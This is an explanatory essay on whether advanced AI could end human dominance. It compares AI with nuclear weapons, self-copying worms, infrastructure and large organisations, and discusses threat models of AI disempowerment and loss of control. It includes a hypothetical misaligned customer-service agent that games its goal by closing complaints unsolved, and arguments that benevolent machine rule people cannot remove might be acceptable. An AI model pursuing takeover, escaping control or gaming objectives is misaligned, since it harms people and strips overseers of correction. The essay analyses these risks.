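# Could advanced AI threaten human dominance, unlike earlier technologies?

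## What human dominance is and how it could be lost

Human dominance, or human primacy, means that humans, rather than another species or kind of agent, largely decide what happens in the world. No other animal has comparable control, and no machine has taken it from humans. Whether a machine could do so is one of the main disputes about artificial intelligence (AI), the branch of engineering that builds machines to do work that requires intelligence when people do it. Samuel Butler explored the idea before computers existed, in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, and Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, cited the book when he wrote about people losing control to machines, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recounts.

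Humans can be dominant under this definition even though earthquakes and viruses also shape events, many human effects on the world are unintended, and no one directs the species. "Humans" here refers to the species as a whole rather than to each person, so humans would be dominant whether billions of people shared power or one family held all of it.

### What the position consists of today

One rough measure of dominance is biomass, the combined weight of all the members of a group. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) drew on hundreds of studies to estimate the biomass of every major group of living things, measured by carbon content. The estimates were about 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon for humans, 0.1 billion for livestock and 0.007 billion for wild mammals. Humans therefore make up roughly 36% of all mammals by weight, livestock 60% and wild mammals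 4%.

Estimates of these shares have barely changed in later work. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), which uses estimates that Lior Greenspoon and colleagues published in 2023, gives 36% for humans, 59% for livestock and pets, and 5% for wild mammals, including whales. The world's dogs weigh about as much as all wild land mammals. The wild mammal figure is the least certain, because researchers have population reports for only about 6% of wild land mammal species and model the rest. But those few species account for most of the weight of wild land mammals, and the wild share is far below 10% under any reasonable assumption.

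Greenspoon's team has since calculated that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in 1850 and weigh about 60 million now, while humans and their domesticated animals have reached about 1.1 billion, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025). *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025), in the magazine Nautilus, noted that wild mammals still made up around half of the total in 1850.

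The mammal figures are evidence of human dominance because human choices and activity largely account for them, not because weight alone amounts to dominance. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that all life on Earth contains about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, including 450 billion in plants and 70 billion in bacteria. Humans account for about one part in ten thousand, in the same range as termites or a single species of Antarctic krill. Cattle outweigh humans but are not dominant. There are so many of them because people breed them, feed them and decide when they die.

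The same is true of animals that people do not farm. Industrial hunting, mainly in the mid-twentieth century, reduced great whale populations, and governments banned it about forty years ago. North America's white-tailed deer have recovered because people chose to conserve them (Daily Maverick, 2025). The animals had no part in these decisions. The whales show the limits of human control, because their numbers have recovered only very partially since the ban. Humans also did enormous damage long before they could have planned it. Human activity contributed to the extinction of around half of large land mammal species between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, according to Bar-On and colleagues.

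### The machines in question

An AI model is a computer program that generates outputs from inputs. Developers usually create it by having it learn from data instead of writing its rules by hand. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines the term similarly in its glossary. People use models through AI systems, which combine one or more models with other parts such as a user interface and content filters.

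An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps, instead of only answering when asked. If you ask a chatbot for a cheap flight, it lists some. An agent with a web browser and a bank card can compare prices, pick a flight, pay for it, and try another airline if the payment fails. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats this freedom to continue without approval at every stage as a matter of engineering and deployment, which implies nothing about consciousness.

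A system is misaligned if it has or acts on goals that its makers and users did not intend and would not want. It need not be malicious. Suppose a company trains a customer-service agent to close complaints quickly, and the agent learns to pursue closed complaints while leaving the customers' problems unsolved. That agent is misaligned, whereas an agent that crashes halfway through a complaint is only malfunctioning.

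Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom influentially defined it, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Breadth is the hardest requirement to meet. A program that beats every human at the board game Go does not qualify, and neither does a system that writes excellent software but cannot manage a simple job in an unfamiliar setting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 independent experts helped to write, calls the abilities of leading systems "jagged" because the systems excel at some difficult tasks and fail at other, simpler ones.

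### Power, and three ways of losing it

Worries about AI and human dominance are worries about power, which can mean more than one thing. Adam Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* uses a working definition from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which power is whatever helps many different agents reach many different goals. Money is one example, since it is useful to both hospitals and arms dealers. Energy, knowledge and allies are others.

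This is power *to* do things, which differs from power *over* people, the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not. The distinction matters because one party can gain a great deal of power to do things without anyone else losing any, as when a researcher finds a cure for cancer and gets rich from it.

Power over people does not always disempower them. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, of an honourable basketball coach. The coach sets the training and decides who plays where, and the players do things they would not otherwise have done. But they have consented to this, and the coach uses the authority to sharpen their skills, help them bond and further their careers. It would be odd to call the players disempowered. Power over someone disempowers them when it is illegitimate. Bales stays mostly neutral on what makes power illegitimate, though he thinks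 it plausibly matters whether the holder could use it against the interests of the people under it, or without responding to those interests.

He then separates three forms of disempowerment.

*Domination* is illegitimate power over what people do. A restaurant owner who keeps a migrant cook's passport in the office safe may be pleasant, but the cook still works the extra shift when asked, because the owner could punish a refusal severely. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, the ability to interfere in this way is domination even if the owner never uses it. Bales concentrates on power that someone actually exercises. He thinks that if AI systems became as capable as he assumes for the sake of argument, they would plausibly dominate people in Pettit's sense anyway, and the open question is whether they would use that power.

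*Incapacitation* is losing the means to build a good life, which include friendships and a sense of purpose as well as food and shelter. A mill that pollutes a river can incapacitate a fishing village downstream, even if the mill's owner gives the villagers no orders and doesn't know they exist. In this form, the powerful can harm people without any contact with them, by changing the world that both depend on.

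*Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Something similar happens to a town's residents when the government abolishes their council and sends officials from the capital to run the town. The residents may live as well as before, with good schools and regular rubbish collection, but they have no say in whether the town gets a port or a prison. The comparison is imperfect because the officials are human. In Bales's sense, humanity is disenfranchised only if AI systems, rather than people, play the key role in how society develops. A single dictator's whims would count as human influence, just as a vote of all humanity would.

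Any one of these can happen without the other two. For example, the cook may eat well and vote, and the villagers may have no master. Only disenfranchisement bears directly on human dominance, because most people could be dominated or incapacitated while other people still decided how the world goes.

Human dominance also comes in degrees. Bales imagines a future in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. Humans would still be dominant on Earth but would have no say in nearly everything that happened elsewhere. He counts this as disenfranchisement, but leaves it fairly open whether "disempowerment" is the right word for people who can still build a flourishing society.

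### Four outcomes that people often confuse

People who argue about the dangers of AI often conflate different bad outcomes. Four of these need to be distinguished because they differ in who survives and who makes the decisions.

| Outcome | What it means | Do people survive? | Do humans still decide how the world goes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No living human remains | No | No |
| Collapse of civilisation | Societies suffer a large and lasting loss of industry, organisation and institutions | Yes, perhaps far fewer | Yes, with much less reach |
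| Lasting loss of influence | Living people can no longer shape the decisions that matter, or take them back | Yes, perhaps in comfort | No |
| Rule by a few | A small group holds power over everybody else | Yes | Yes, but only a few of them |

Extinction is the hardest outcome to argue for. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a catastrophe could kill billions of people without causing extinction. Humans live all over the planet, and some depend much less than others on the infrastructure a disaster would destroy. An argument that AI could bring down global institutions therefore needs a further step to show that it could kill everyone, and people who make the argument often leave that step out.

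A collapse may not be permanent. Societies that lose their industry might rebuild it, and they could recover without reproducing today's states and technologies. A century without recovery would not by itself prove that survivors will never recover. Anyone who claims that a collapse is irreversible has to explain what would prevent rebuilding.

Lasting loss of influence is the hardest of the four to recognise, since it can happen without a disaster. People often delegate work to doctors, pilots and accountants while keeping the ability to change the rules or hire someone else, so handing work to machines does not by itself cause a lasting loss. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, the loss becomes lasting once people have no realistic way to take decisions back. They add that judging whether this has happened is partly a moral question, because it depends on which forms of influence matter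 and whose interests count.

This outcome could also raise the risk of extinction, even before anyone had died. People who care whether humanity survives now make many of the decisions that affect its survival, and Bales regards this as a safeguard. A civilisation shaped by AI systems with no concern for people would lack that safeguard.

Another common phrase, "loss of control", covers very different outcomes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Read literally, this definition could include a limited system that nobody can switch off, even if humans still decide almost everything else. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* restricts the term to catastrophic cases, but still allows for a range of severity. If control cannot be regained, the result might be a dystopia or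 the complete marginalisation of humanity rather than extinction.

### Three hard cases

Suppose that AI systems govern the world well. People are healthy, rich and mostly content. The systems ask them what they want and usually provide it, but people could not remove the systems if they wished to. Whether these people are dominated depends on the theory of domination. Pettit compares such freedom to that of a horse whose rider lets it wander. The horse is not free, because the rider can pick up the reins at any time. Bales discusses another view, on which power used for people's benefit need not dominate them.

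Some people would welcome the arrangement. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, said in 1970 that computers might keep humans as pets if humans were lucky, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak has said that he would like to be the family pet. In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) defends the idea more carefully. He argues that if people should reject any being that could overrule them at will, they should also want there to be no God, however good, and many who value freedom would not accept that. He also imagines a decadent future humanity that tries to destroy every alien civilisation that might rival it. He thinks an AI that could stop this would be better, all things considered, than one that could never act against human interests. So people should perhaps want as much freedom as they can have while someone can still overrule them for the right reasons, much as parents overrule children.

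The comparison with parents is weaker than it first appears. Luck grants that adults lack the vulnerability that justifies authority over children, and children also grow up and leave home, which people under permanent machine government would not. He is also not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler. But his argument is about whether the arrangement would be bad, and he accepts that it would reduce human freedom. Human dominance would have ended under this arrangement, because the machines would decide how the world goes and people would have influence only for as long as the machines allowed it. People would be in a similar position to white-tailed deer, which are doing well because another species has decided that they should.

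People have lost dominance in this case because they cannot remove the machines. If they could, they would only have delegated the work of government. In practice, it might be difficult to tell the two situations apart. A parliament could keep the legal right to switch the systems off long after doing so would leave everyone without food. Dominance consists of effective influence, and Sienicki and Sienicki observe that formal authority can outlast it.

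If a dictator ruled the whole world through AI systems that did exactly what he told them, human dominance would continue, because a human would still decide how the world goes. Nearly everyone else would lose power. They would suffer domination, and also incapacitation if he took their land or livelihoods. Their lives could easily be worse than in the comfortable world run by machines. The distinction matters because the two dangers call for different precautions. Making AI systems more obedient guards against rule by machines, but it does not stop a dictator and might well help him. If the dictator approved whatever his systems proposed and could not manage without them, human dominance would be lost, as in the previous case.

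The last case is a nuclear war that destroys the great powers and leaves scattered survivors, with no machine or other species in a position to rule them. One could argue that human dominance has ended here too, because people who spend their days looking for clean water have little say in how the world goes. Much that governments and companies used to decide would depend on the weather, disease and luck. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that sufficient disruption alone can make humans lose control, without any AI gaining it, and the same must be true of a war.

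Still, dominance as defined here is a comparative position, so humans could lose control over events without losing dominance. Survivors of a nuclear war would have less power than their grandparents had, but no other agent would have more power than they did or stand in the way if they tried to rebuild. The evidence of the large mammals suggests that human dominance is older than factories and governments, since small bands of people with stone tools already had more influence over which animals survived than any of those animals did. Even if it left survivors, a nuclear war would be among the worst events in history, but it would end human dominance only if it killed everyone.

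## Did any earlier technology threaten human dominance?

A technology could end human dominance either by killing everyone or by leaving people alive but with something else making the decisions. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases are the obvious candidates for mass killing. The candidates for taking over decisions are more varied: automatic weapons; programs that copy themselves; systems that few people can now do without, such as electricity grids; and large organisations. Serious writers have described nearly all of these as threats to human control.

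### Weapons that could kill almost everyone

Nine countries had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, including between 2,100 and 2,200 on high alert for launch at short notice. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the Cold War peak at about 70,300, in 1986. Most of the reduction since then came in the 1990s, and the number of usable warheads is now rising again.

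If the leading models are right, hunger would kill far more people in a nuclear war than the explosions. Burning cities would send up soot, and any soot that rose above the rain clouds could block sunlight for years, an effect known as nuclear winter. Crops would then fail even in countries far from the fighting. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) cites a 2007 estimate that a billion people could starve. Later modelling of climate, crops and fisheries produced estimates of more than 2 billion deaths after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

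The figure of 5 billion comes from a scenario in which 4,400 warheads hit cities and 150 million tonnes of soot reach the upper atmosphere. The explosions kill about 360 million people. Three or four years later, the main crops yield around 90% fewer calories. The modellers assumed that countries would stop exporting food and that people would eat half the grain now fed to livestock. They worked out how many people the remaining food could keep alive on a minimum ration, and counted everyone else as starving by the end of the second year. That came to about 5.3 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the countries they studied.

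These numbers are very uncertain. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, uses 2,000 warheads for its largest scenario, less than half as many as in the 5 billion estimate. Its committee thought that countries at war would be more likely to use about half of their arsenals than all of them. It also found that uncertainty builds up at every step from the explosions to the harvests, and it did not estimate how many people any given war would kill.

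Researchers largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet. Much of the dispute is about whether that much would get there, as Ross (2025) explains in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*. University scientists have generally expected severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have generally doubted it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interests have influenced their judgement, which may be true but doesn't settle how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. Estimates of how many people would die range from nobody to everybody, according to the summary of CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026), which the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon gave at Stanford University.

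Even if 5 billion people died, as estimated, more than a billion would survive. Australia would do better than most countries because its wheat would keep growing. Toon points out that an asteroid impact 66 million years ago had physically similar but more extreme effects and wiped out about three quarters of known species, so nobody can rule out human extinction. But extinction would take a worse catastrophe than the one in the model.

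Whether or not anyone survived a nuclear war, no rival would take over, because a warhead has no further effect once its explosion, fires and fallout are over. While the weapons remain unused, they mainly affect which humans have power. Elaine Scarry argued in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that they give a few leaders a power over everybody else that is incompatible with democracy.

Engineered pathogens, meaning viruses or bacteria that people have altered, are more worrying than nuclear warheads in one respect, because they multiply, so a small release of a contagious virus could reach every continent. Natural diseases give some idea of the possible scale. Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century, before vaccination eradicated it. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that, while trying to make mice infertile, they had accidentally created a mousepox virus that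 killed even vaccinated mice. In December 2024 a large group of scientists warned against creating "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Such organisms might escape the natural enemies that keep other microbes in check, though the scientists thought the technology was probably at least a decade away.

A commission convened by the medical journal The Lancet has ranked nuclear war and the malicious use of AI, including to make biological weapons, highest among 17 threats to health up to 2100. Benton (2026), in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*, reports that the 37 experts compared the threats by the years of healthy life that could be lost to each. This is a sensible way to compare diseases and wars, but it cannot detect a loss of dominance, because a world in which machines made every important decision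 would still score very well if people lived to a hundred in good health.

A pathogen could kill a large share of humanity without becoming a rival. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century. In England, the surviving labourers could demand higher wages, and Parliament tried to hold wages down by law in 1351. The plague had shifted bargaining power from employers to labourers, but humans still held all of it.

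### Letting a machine launch the missiles

Automatic launch systems are a harder case, because they would transfer the decision to launch to a machine. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1959 that his country's rockets would fire automatically. Perimeter, a Soviet system first tested in 1984, came closest to this. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand.

Perimeter was a way to retaliate after an American strike had killed the Soviet leadership. Podvig (2025) describes how it worked in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the warning system reported an attack, the country's leaders could issue a preliminary command. This connected the channels for sending a launch order and authorised a reserve command post to act if it confirmed that nuclear explosions had taken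 place and that both the leaders and the General Staff's central command post were gone. The reserve post could then launch special missiles that would transmit the launch order directly to the silos, bypassing every commander in between.

Podvig reports that the system never operated without anyone at the controls, contrary to the popular version of the story. Soviet officials discussed such a mode in the 1980s. They considered switching it on in a crisis and telling the Americans, presumably to discourage them from trying to kill the leadership, but Podvig says the idea had too little support among the leaders. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation, though nobody outside Russia knows how much freedom the reserve post's crew had. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, even a much more alarming account, published by Nicholas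 Thompson in Wired in 2009, left the final decision to one man in a bunker.

If the Soviet leaders had switched on a fully automatic mode, a fairly simple machine would have had final control over a decision that could kill billions of people for as long as the mode stayed on. So people can give a machine an irreversible decision even if it isn't intelligent. But the machine would have made only that one decision, following a rule that people had written, and none after the launch. People could have switched the system off at any time before the attack.

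People were also useful in this system because they could doubt the machines' warnings. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that several missiles were coming from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, looked for visual confirmation, found none and reported a false alarm. Many accounts credit him with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig's description of Soviet procedure suggests that this is too simple. Petrov's judgement mattered, but the leadership normally expected to wait for explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch, which left time to discover a mistake.

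That margin may have shrunk. Russia's published doctrine now allows for a nuclear response to reliable warning of a missile attack, though Podvig doubts that this is the preferred option. Kristensen and Korda write that AI now contributes to many nuclear command systems. Secrecy makes it hard to know more, but analysts assume that AI is used mainly for support work, such as maintenance and training, and that it has no authority to launch.

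### Things that copy themselves

Unlike a warhead or an automatic launch system, a computer worm can copy itself from one machine to another. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that spread across the early internet. It often infected the same computer many times, which slowed machines until they were useless. The usual estimate is that it reached about 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the internet. Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, later recalled that this figure came from someone guessing that the network had 60,000 computers and that the worm might have infected ten per cent of them.

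Morris lost control of the worm within hours. Another friend posted an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the network was so disrupted that the message arrived too late to help much. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere took the worm apart, worked out how it spread and sent out fixes. Meanwhile, many institutions disconnected their computers. The outbreak was largely over in a few days. A court later sentenced Morris to probation, community service and a fine.

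Like the machine takeovers people often imagine, the worm spread without permission and its maker could not recall it. But it could not adapt when people studied it and changed their defences, because it only did what Morris had written. It used the computers it reached only to spread to others. Six thousand human spies in six thousand offices would have been a greater threat, even if they had arrived much more slowly, because they could have changed tactics and put their access to other uses.

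In his 2000 Wired essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, the building of machines from individual molecules. He argued that these technologies might be far more dangerous than earlier ones because one self-copying machine can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Small groups might also be able to make such things without the rare materials and large factories that nuclear weapons require. Joy thought the only realistic protection was to give up some kinds of research altogether.

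The best-known danger of this kind was "grey goo", a term the engineer Eric Drexler introduced in 1986 for tiny machines that consume living things to copy themselves. Nobody has built anything like it. Drexler himself argued in 2004, with Chris Phoenix, that molecular manufacturing would not need machines that could copy themselves in the wild, and that such machines would be hard to make and of little use to a manufacturer. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid objected to Joy more broadly. They thought he had predicted how the technology would advance as if governments, markets and researchers would do nothing in response.

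Joy may yet be right about some of this, especially about biology. But grey goo would threaten human dominance as nuclear war would, by killing people. Something that spreads without making decisions can destroy the position humans hold but cannot take it over, even if its influence is enormous. More than two billion years ago, bacteria that produced oxygen changed the whole atmosphere and made animal life possible. They have had more effect on the planet than any government, without planning or deciding anything.

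### Technologies that people cannot give up

Some technologies have changed human life more thoroughly than any weapon, because people came to depend on them. Farming is the oldest of these. Hunting and gathering probably never supported more than about ten million people, and there are now more than eight billion. Skeletons show that many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the foragers before them, but once populations had grown, people could not return to foraging without mass starvation. Yuval Noah Harari suggested in *Sapiens* (2011) that wheat had domesticated humans, who cleared fields for it, carried water to it and spread it around the world.

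Electricity has made people dependent much faster. On 28 April 2025, nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Trains stopped between stations, card payments failed and many phones lost their signal. Computers now run the banks, the hospitals and the grid, so a failure in one can quickly spread to the others. Most people in rich countries could not feed themselves for a month without electricity and computers, and no parliament could vote to abolish them.

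The French thinker Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, that "technique" had already taken control from people. He used the word for all efficient methods in every field of life, including administration and advertising as well as machinery. He argued, roughly, that efficiency removes choice, because anyone who refuses a better method loses to someone who adopts it. A haulage company that plans its routes by hand will lose customers to one that uses software, even if its owner would rather not use software. Each new method then creates problems that require further methods. Ellul compared the human role in this process to that of a coin in a slot machine. People still make the choices, but in his view the outcome no longer depends on what they value.

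Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, examined the idea that technology had escaped human control in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He was interested in how people come to adjust their goals to suit the means they have, which he called "reverse adaptation", and did not think that machines had wills of their own. For example, a hospital might buy a booking system designed for fifteen-minute appointments. At first, the doctors might complain that some patients need longer. A few years later, the managers might treat fifteen minutes as the proper length and regard a doctor who takes thirty as inefficient, even though nobody had decided that patients should have less time.

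People can lose influence over their own lives this way, and Ellul was right that competition can push everyone into a result few of them wanted. But depending on a thing is different from obeying it. People depend on oxygen more completely than on any machine, yet they are not governed by it. Wheat has benefited from humans much as cattle have, by becoming useful to a species that decides how much of it to grow. When the power failed in Spain and Portugal, engineers had to restart the grid, but it could not demand anything of them in return.

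People have also redirected technologies that once looked unstoppable. In 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although refrigerators and aerosol cans relied on them. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. These examples are weaker than they look because engineers had found substitutes, and Ellul could say that one technique had merely replaced another. But people made these changes to avoid skin cancer and lead poisoning, and efficiency alone would have given them no reason to ban lead.

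Winner suggested a practical way to find out how much control people still have over a technology, which is to disconnect from it deliberately for a while and see what they cannot do without it. People who tried this with farming or electricity would find that they depend on it severely, but not that it makes decisions for them. In the comfortable world under machine government described in the previous section, people could not remove the machines, and the machines made the decisions. People have been unable to give up farming for thousands of years, but this has not ended human dominance because farming does not make decisions.

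### States and companies

Large organisations are the most serious earlier candidates for non-human rule because they make decisions. Thomas Hobbes began *Leviathan* (1651) by comparing the state to an "artificial man", larger and stronger than a natural one, which people had made for their own protection. Officials were its joints, rewards and punishments its nerves, and the sovereign's authority its soul. Hobbes disapproved of powerful corporations, which he compared to worms in the intestines.

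In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman builds on Hobbes to argue that people have lived with powerful artificial agents for centuries: states and corporations. States and corporations can own property, borrow money, make promises, fight wars and outlive everyone who works for them. A government can take on a debt today that people not yet born will repay. Runciman thinks that these agents made the modern world possible, including its wealth, long lives and industrial wars, and that people gave them a great deal of control long before anyone built a computer.

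An organisation can want something that most of its members do not, as Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in *Group Agency* (2011). Suppose that a company's three directors agree to open a factory provided there is enough demand for its products and the site is safe. The first thinks both conditions are met. The second thinks there is enough demand but the site is unsafe, and the third thinks the site is safe but there is not enough demand. A majority therefore accepts each condition. If the company votes on each condition separately and follows the results, it will open the factory, although two of its three directors think it should not.

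The East India Company is the best historical test of how much power a company can gain. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia, and it remained mainly a trading business for a century and a half. For much of its early history, a few dozen permanent staff ran its head office in London. Then its soldiers defeated the ruler of Bengal and his allies, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes from tens of millions of people. By 1803, according to William Dalrymple's history *The Anarchy* (2019), it had an army of about 200,000 men, twice the size of Britain's. By the 1850s, while still a company with shareholders, it directly governed roughly three fifths of the Indian subcontinent and supervised the princes who ruled most of the rest.

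Very few of the East India Company's owners had set out to conquer India. Wars were expensive and reduced dividends, and the directors often objected to them. In 1784 the British Parliament declared by law that schemes of conquest in India were contrary to the nation's wishes and honour, but the conquests continued. Letters from London took around six months to arrive, and the company's officers in India could usually argue that they needed another war to protect what they had won in the last one. Taxes paid for soldiers, who helped the company collect more taxes. Few if any people in the company appear to have wanted a famine, but it kept collecting taxes during the Bengal famine of 1769 and 1770, when at least a million people died, and probably many more.

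For the farmers of Bengal, the company was an alien power that took their food and didn't answer to them. In Bales's terms, it dominated and incapacitated them. If an artificial agent made of people could do this, one could say that humans lost their dominance in India in the eighteenth century and that AI would only be the latest such agent.

This conclusion has two problems. The first is that individuals were responsible for much of what the company did. Richard Wellesley, who became governor-general in 1798, greatly expanded its territory because he wanted an empire. The directors did not want one, so they eventually had him recalled. No one had planned the overall result, but ambitious men chose many of the steps towards it.

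The other is that the company depended entirely on people who could refuse its orders. In 1857, all but 7,796 of the roughly 139,000 Indian soldiers in its Bengal army rebelled, according to Dalrymple's *The Last Mughal* (2006). British forces and loyal Indian troops put the rebellion down with great brutality, but Parliament then ended the company's rule. It transferred the company's territories and army to the Crown in 1858, and the company itself was dissolved in 1874.

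People have only limited power to resist such agents. The rebels lost, and their country passed from one artificial agent to another, the British state, which kept it for ninety years. A soldier who refuses an order can be killed for it, and a person who leaves one state has to live in another, since states claim nearly all of the habitable land on Earth. Two rival states may also each build nuclear weapons out of fear of the other, even if the people of both would prefer that neither had any. But people have sometimes reversed such decisions. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them around 1990.

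States and companies have come closer to ruling humanity than any machine has. They pursue aims that their members may not share, and they are often very hard to stop. But they depend on people for all of their thinking and, until recently, for most of their work, which limits what they can do. A government that ordered its soldiers to kill everyone would be asking them to kill their own families, as well as the people it needs to carry out its orders.

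The limit holds only while the organisation needs people. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, points out that armies expect officers and soldiers to use their own judgement in narrow circumstances, so that one illegal order or one traitor cannot easily cause a catastrophe. If autonomous systems replaced those officers and soldiers, a single hacker, a plotter inside the army or a misaligned system might gain control of a decisive part of the force. If the East India Company had used 200,000 machines instead of soldiers, it would not have faced a mutiny in 1857 unless the machines had gone wrong.

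### What past false alarms are worth

People have often predicted disaster from new technology. In a 1950 Gallup poll, 19% of Americans said another world war would mean the end of mankind. Before the first nuclear test, some physicists considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and calculated that it could not. Others feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, but it has been running since 2008 without doing so. Joy warned about machines that still do not exist. These examples make it natural to infer that fears about AI will not come true either.

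This argument is reasonable within limits. Alarming predictions get attention, and people who make them rarely suffer much for being wrong, so such predictions will always outnumber disasters. Every claim so far that a machine was about to end human rule has been wrong. Engines did displace another species, the working horse, but people made that decision.

Still, a run of false alarms gives only limited reassurance. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that if something has failed to happen on *n* similar occasions, and there is no other evidence, the chance that it will happen on the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). After twenty false alarms, that is 1 in 22, or about 4.5%, which is far more risk than people would accept when boarding an aeroplane. The exact figure means little, because it depends on which alarms one counts and on treating them as alike, but the rule already favours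 reassurance by assuming that past cases are a good guide to the next one.

Humanity's survival since the invention of nuclear weapons is weak evidence that their risk of causing extinction is small, because they have existed for only about 80 years. If they had carried a 1% risk of extinction each year, humanity would still have had a 45% chance of surviving. Natural risks have a much longer record. Humans have survived for at least 200,000 years, from which researchers have concluded that the natural risk of extinction is very probably below 1 in 14,000 a year. The record also leaves out any case in which everyone died, since nobody would be left to record it. This omission matters less for dominance than for extinction, because people who had lost control to a machine might still be alive to report it.

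Some of the alarms were justified. Nuclear war has not happened, but the danger was real, and people worked hard to reduce it. People also feared the "millennium bug", which was expected to make computers fail on 1 January 2000 because many of them stored years as two digits. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, and others that the repairs had worked. Both were probably partly right, and treating the episode simply as a false alarm would encourage people to skip the repairs next time.

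The strongest reason to doubt that this record applies to AI is that nearly all the earlier technologies were tools. Bombs, computer worms and power grids could not form a plan, notice that people were resisting and try something else, so they did not take over. If AI systems can do these things, the earlier record is weak evidence about them. The closest precedents would then be states and companies, whose record is much worse. They have conquered continents and started wars that most of their people did not want, and they were restrained in the end by their dependence on the people in them.

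Sceptics can reply that this assumes what it needs to prove. Those who see AI as a normal technology think it *is* a tool, and Joy was also sure that the machines he feared would be different from everything before them. Sceptics can fairly ask anyone who says "this time is different" to explain exactly what the difference is. But the history of other machines can't settle the question, because whether AI systems belong on the same list depends on how they work and what they can do.

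## What separates AI from earlier machines, and the case that little does

People who think AI is different from earlier machines usually point out that AI systems act without a person operating them at each step, do many kinds of work, can be copied, can use other tools, and help build their successors. Older machines did some of this too. A thermostat runs a boiler unattended, and engineers have long used lathes to make parts for better lathes. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that it is hard to defend the claim that AI is fundamentally unlike every earlier technology. The differences are mostly of degree, so it matters how large they are now.

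### Acting without an operator

A hammer does nothing until someone swings it. A thermostat works alone, but only by following a rule an engineer chose. An AI agent needs less instruction than either, because it can use the result of each step to choose the next. In ReAct, a 2023 method for building agents, a language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more text) does this by alternating between written reasoning, actions and observations. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the written reasoning may not explain what produced the action, and that the loop can continue while errors accumulate.

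Some people have hoped to keep AI from acting at all. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that even a very capable AI could be a tool like Google Maps, which works out and displays a route that the driver is free to ignore. The writer Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 that agents would outcompete such tools. A person who has to approve every step slows the system down, and a system that can choose what to look up or try will often find better answers. Companies now sell agents widely, so Branwen has been right so far about the commercial pressure.

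Whether an AI system is a tool or an agent depends mostly on how people set it up, since the same model can run as a chatbot or as an agent. The claim that "AI is just a tool" is therefore true of only some uses, and a manager can turn a tool into an agent, or back, by changing its permissions.

How much an agent can do alone is something researchers can measure. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, uses a "time horizon", which is the length of task that a system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then try the same tasks several times each. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

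p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly p falls as t increases. When t equals h, p is one half. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

An agent with a two-hour horizon can have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

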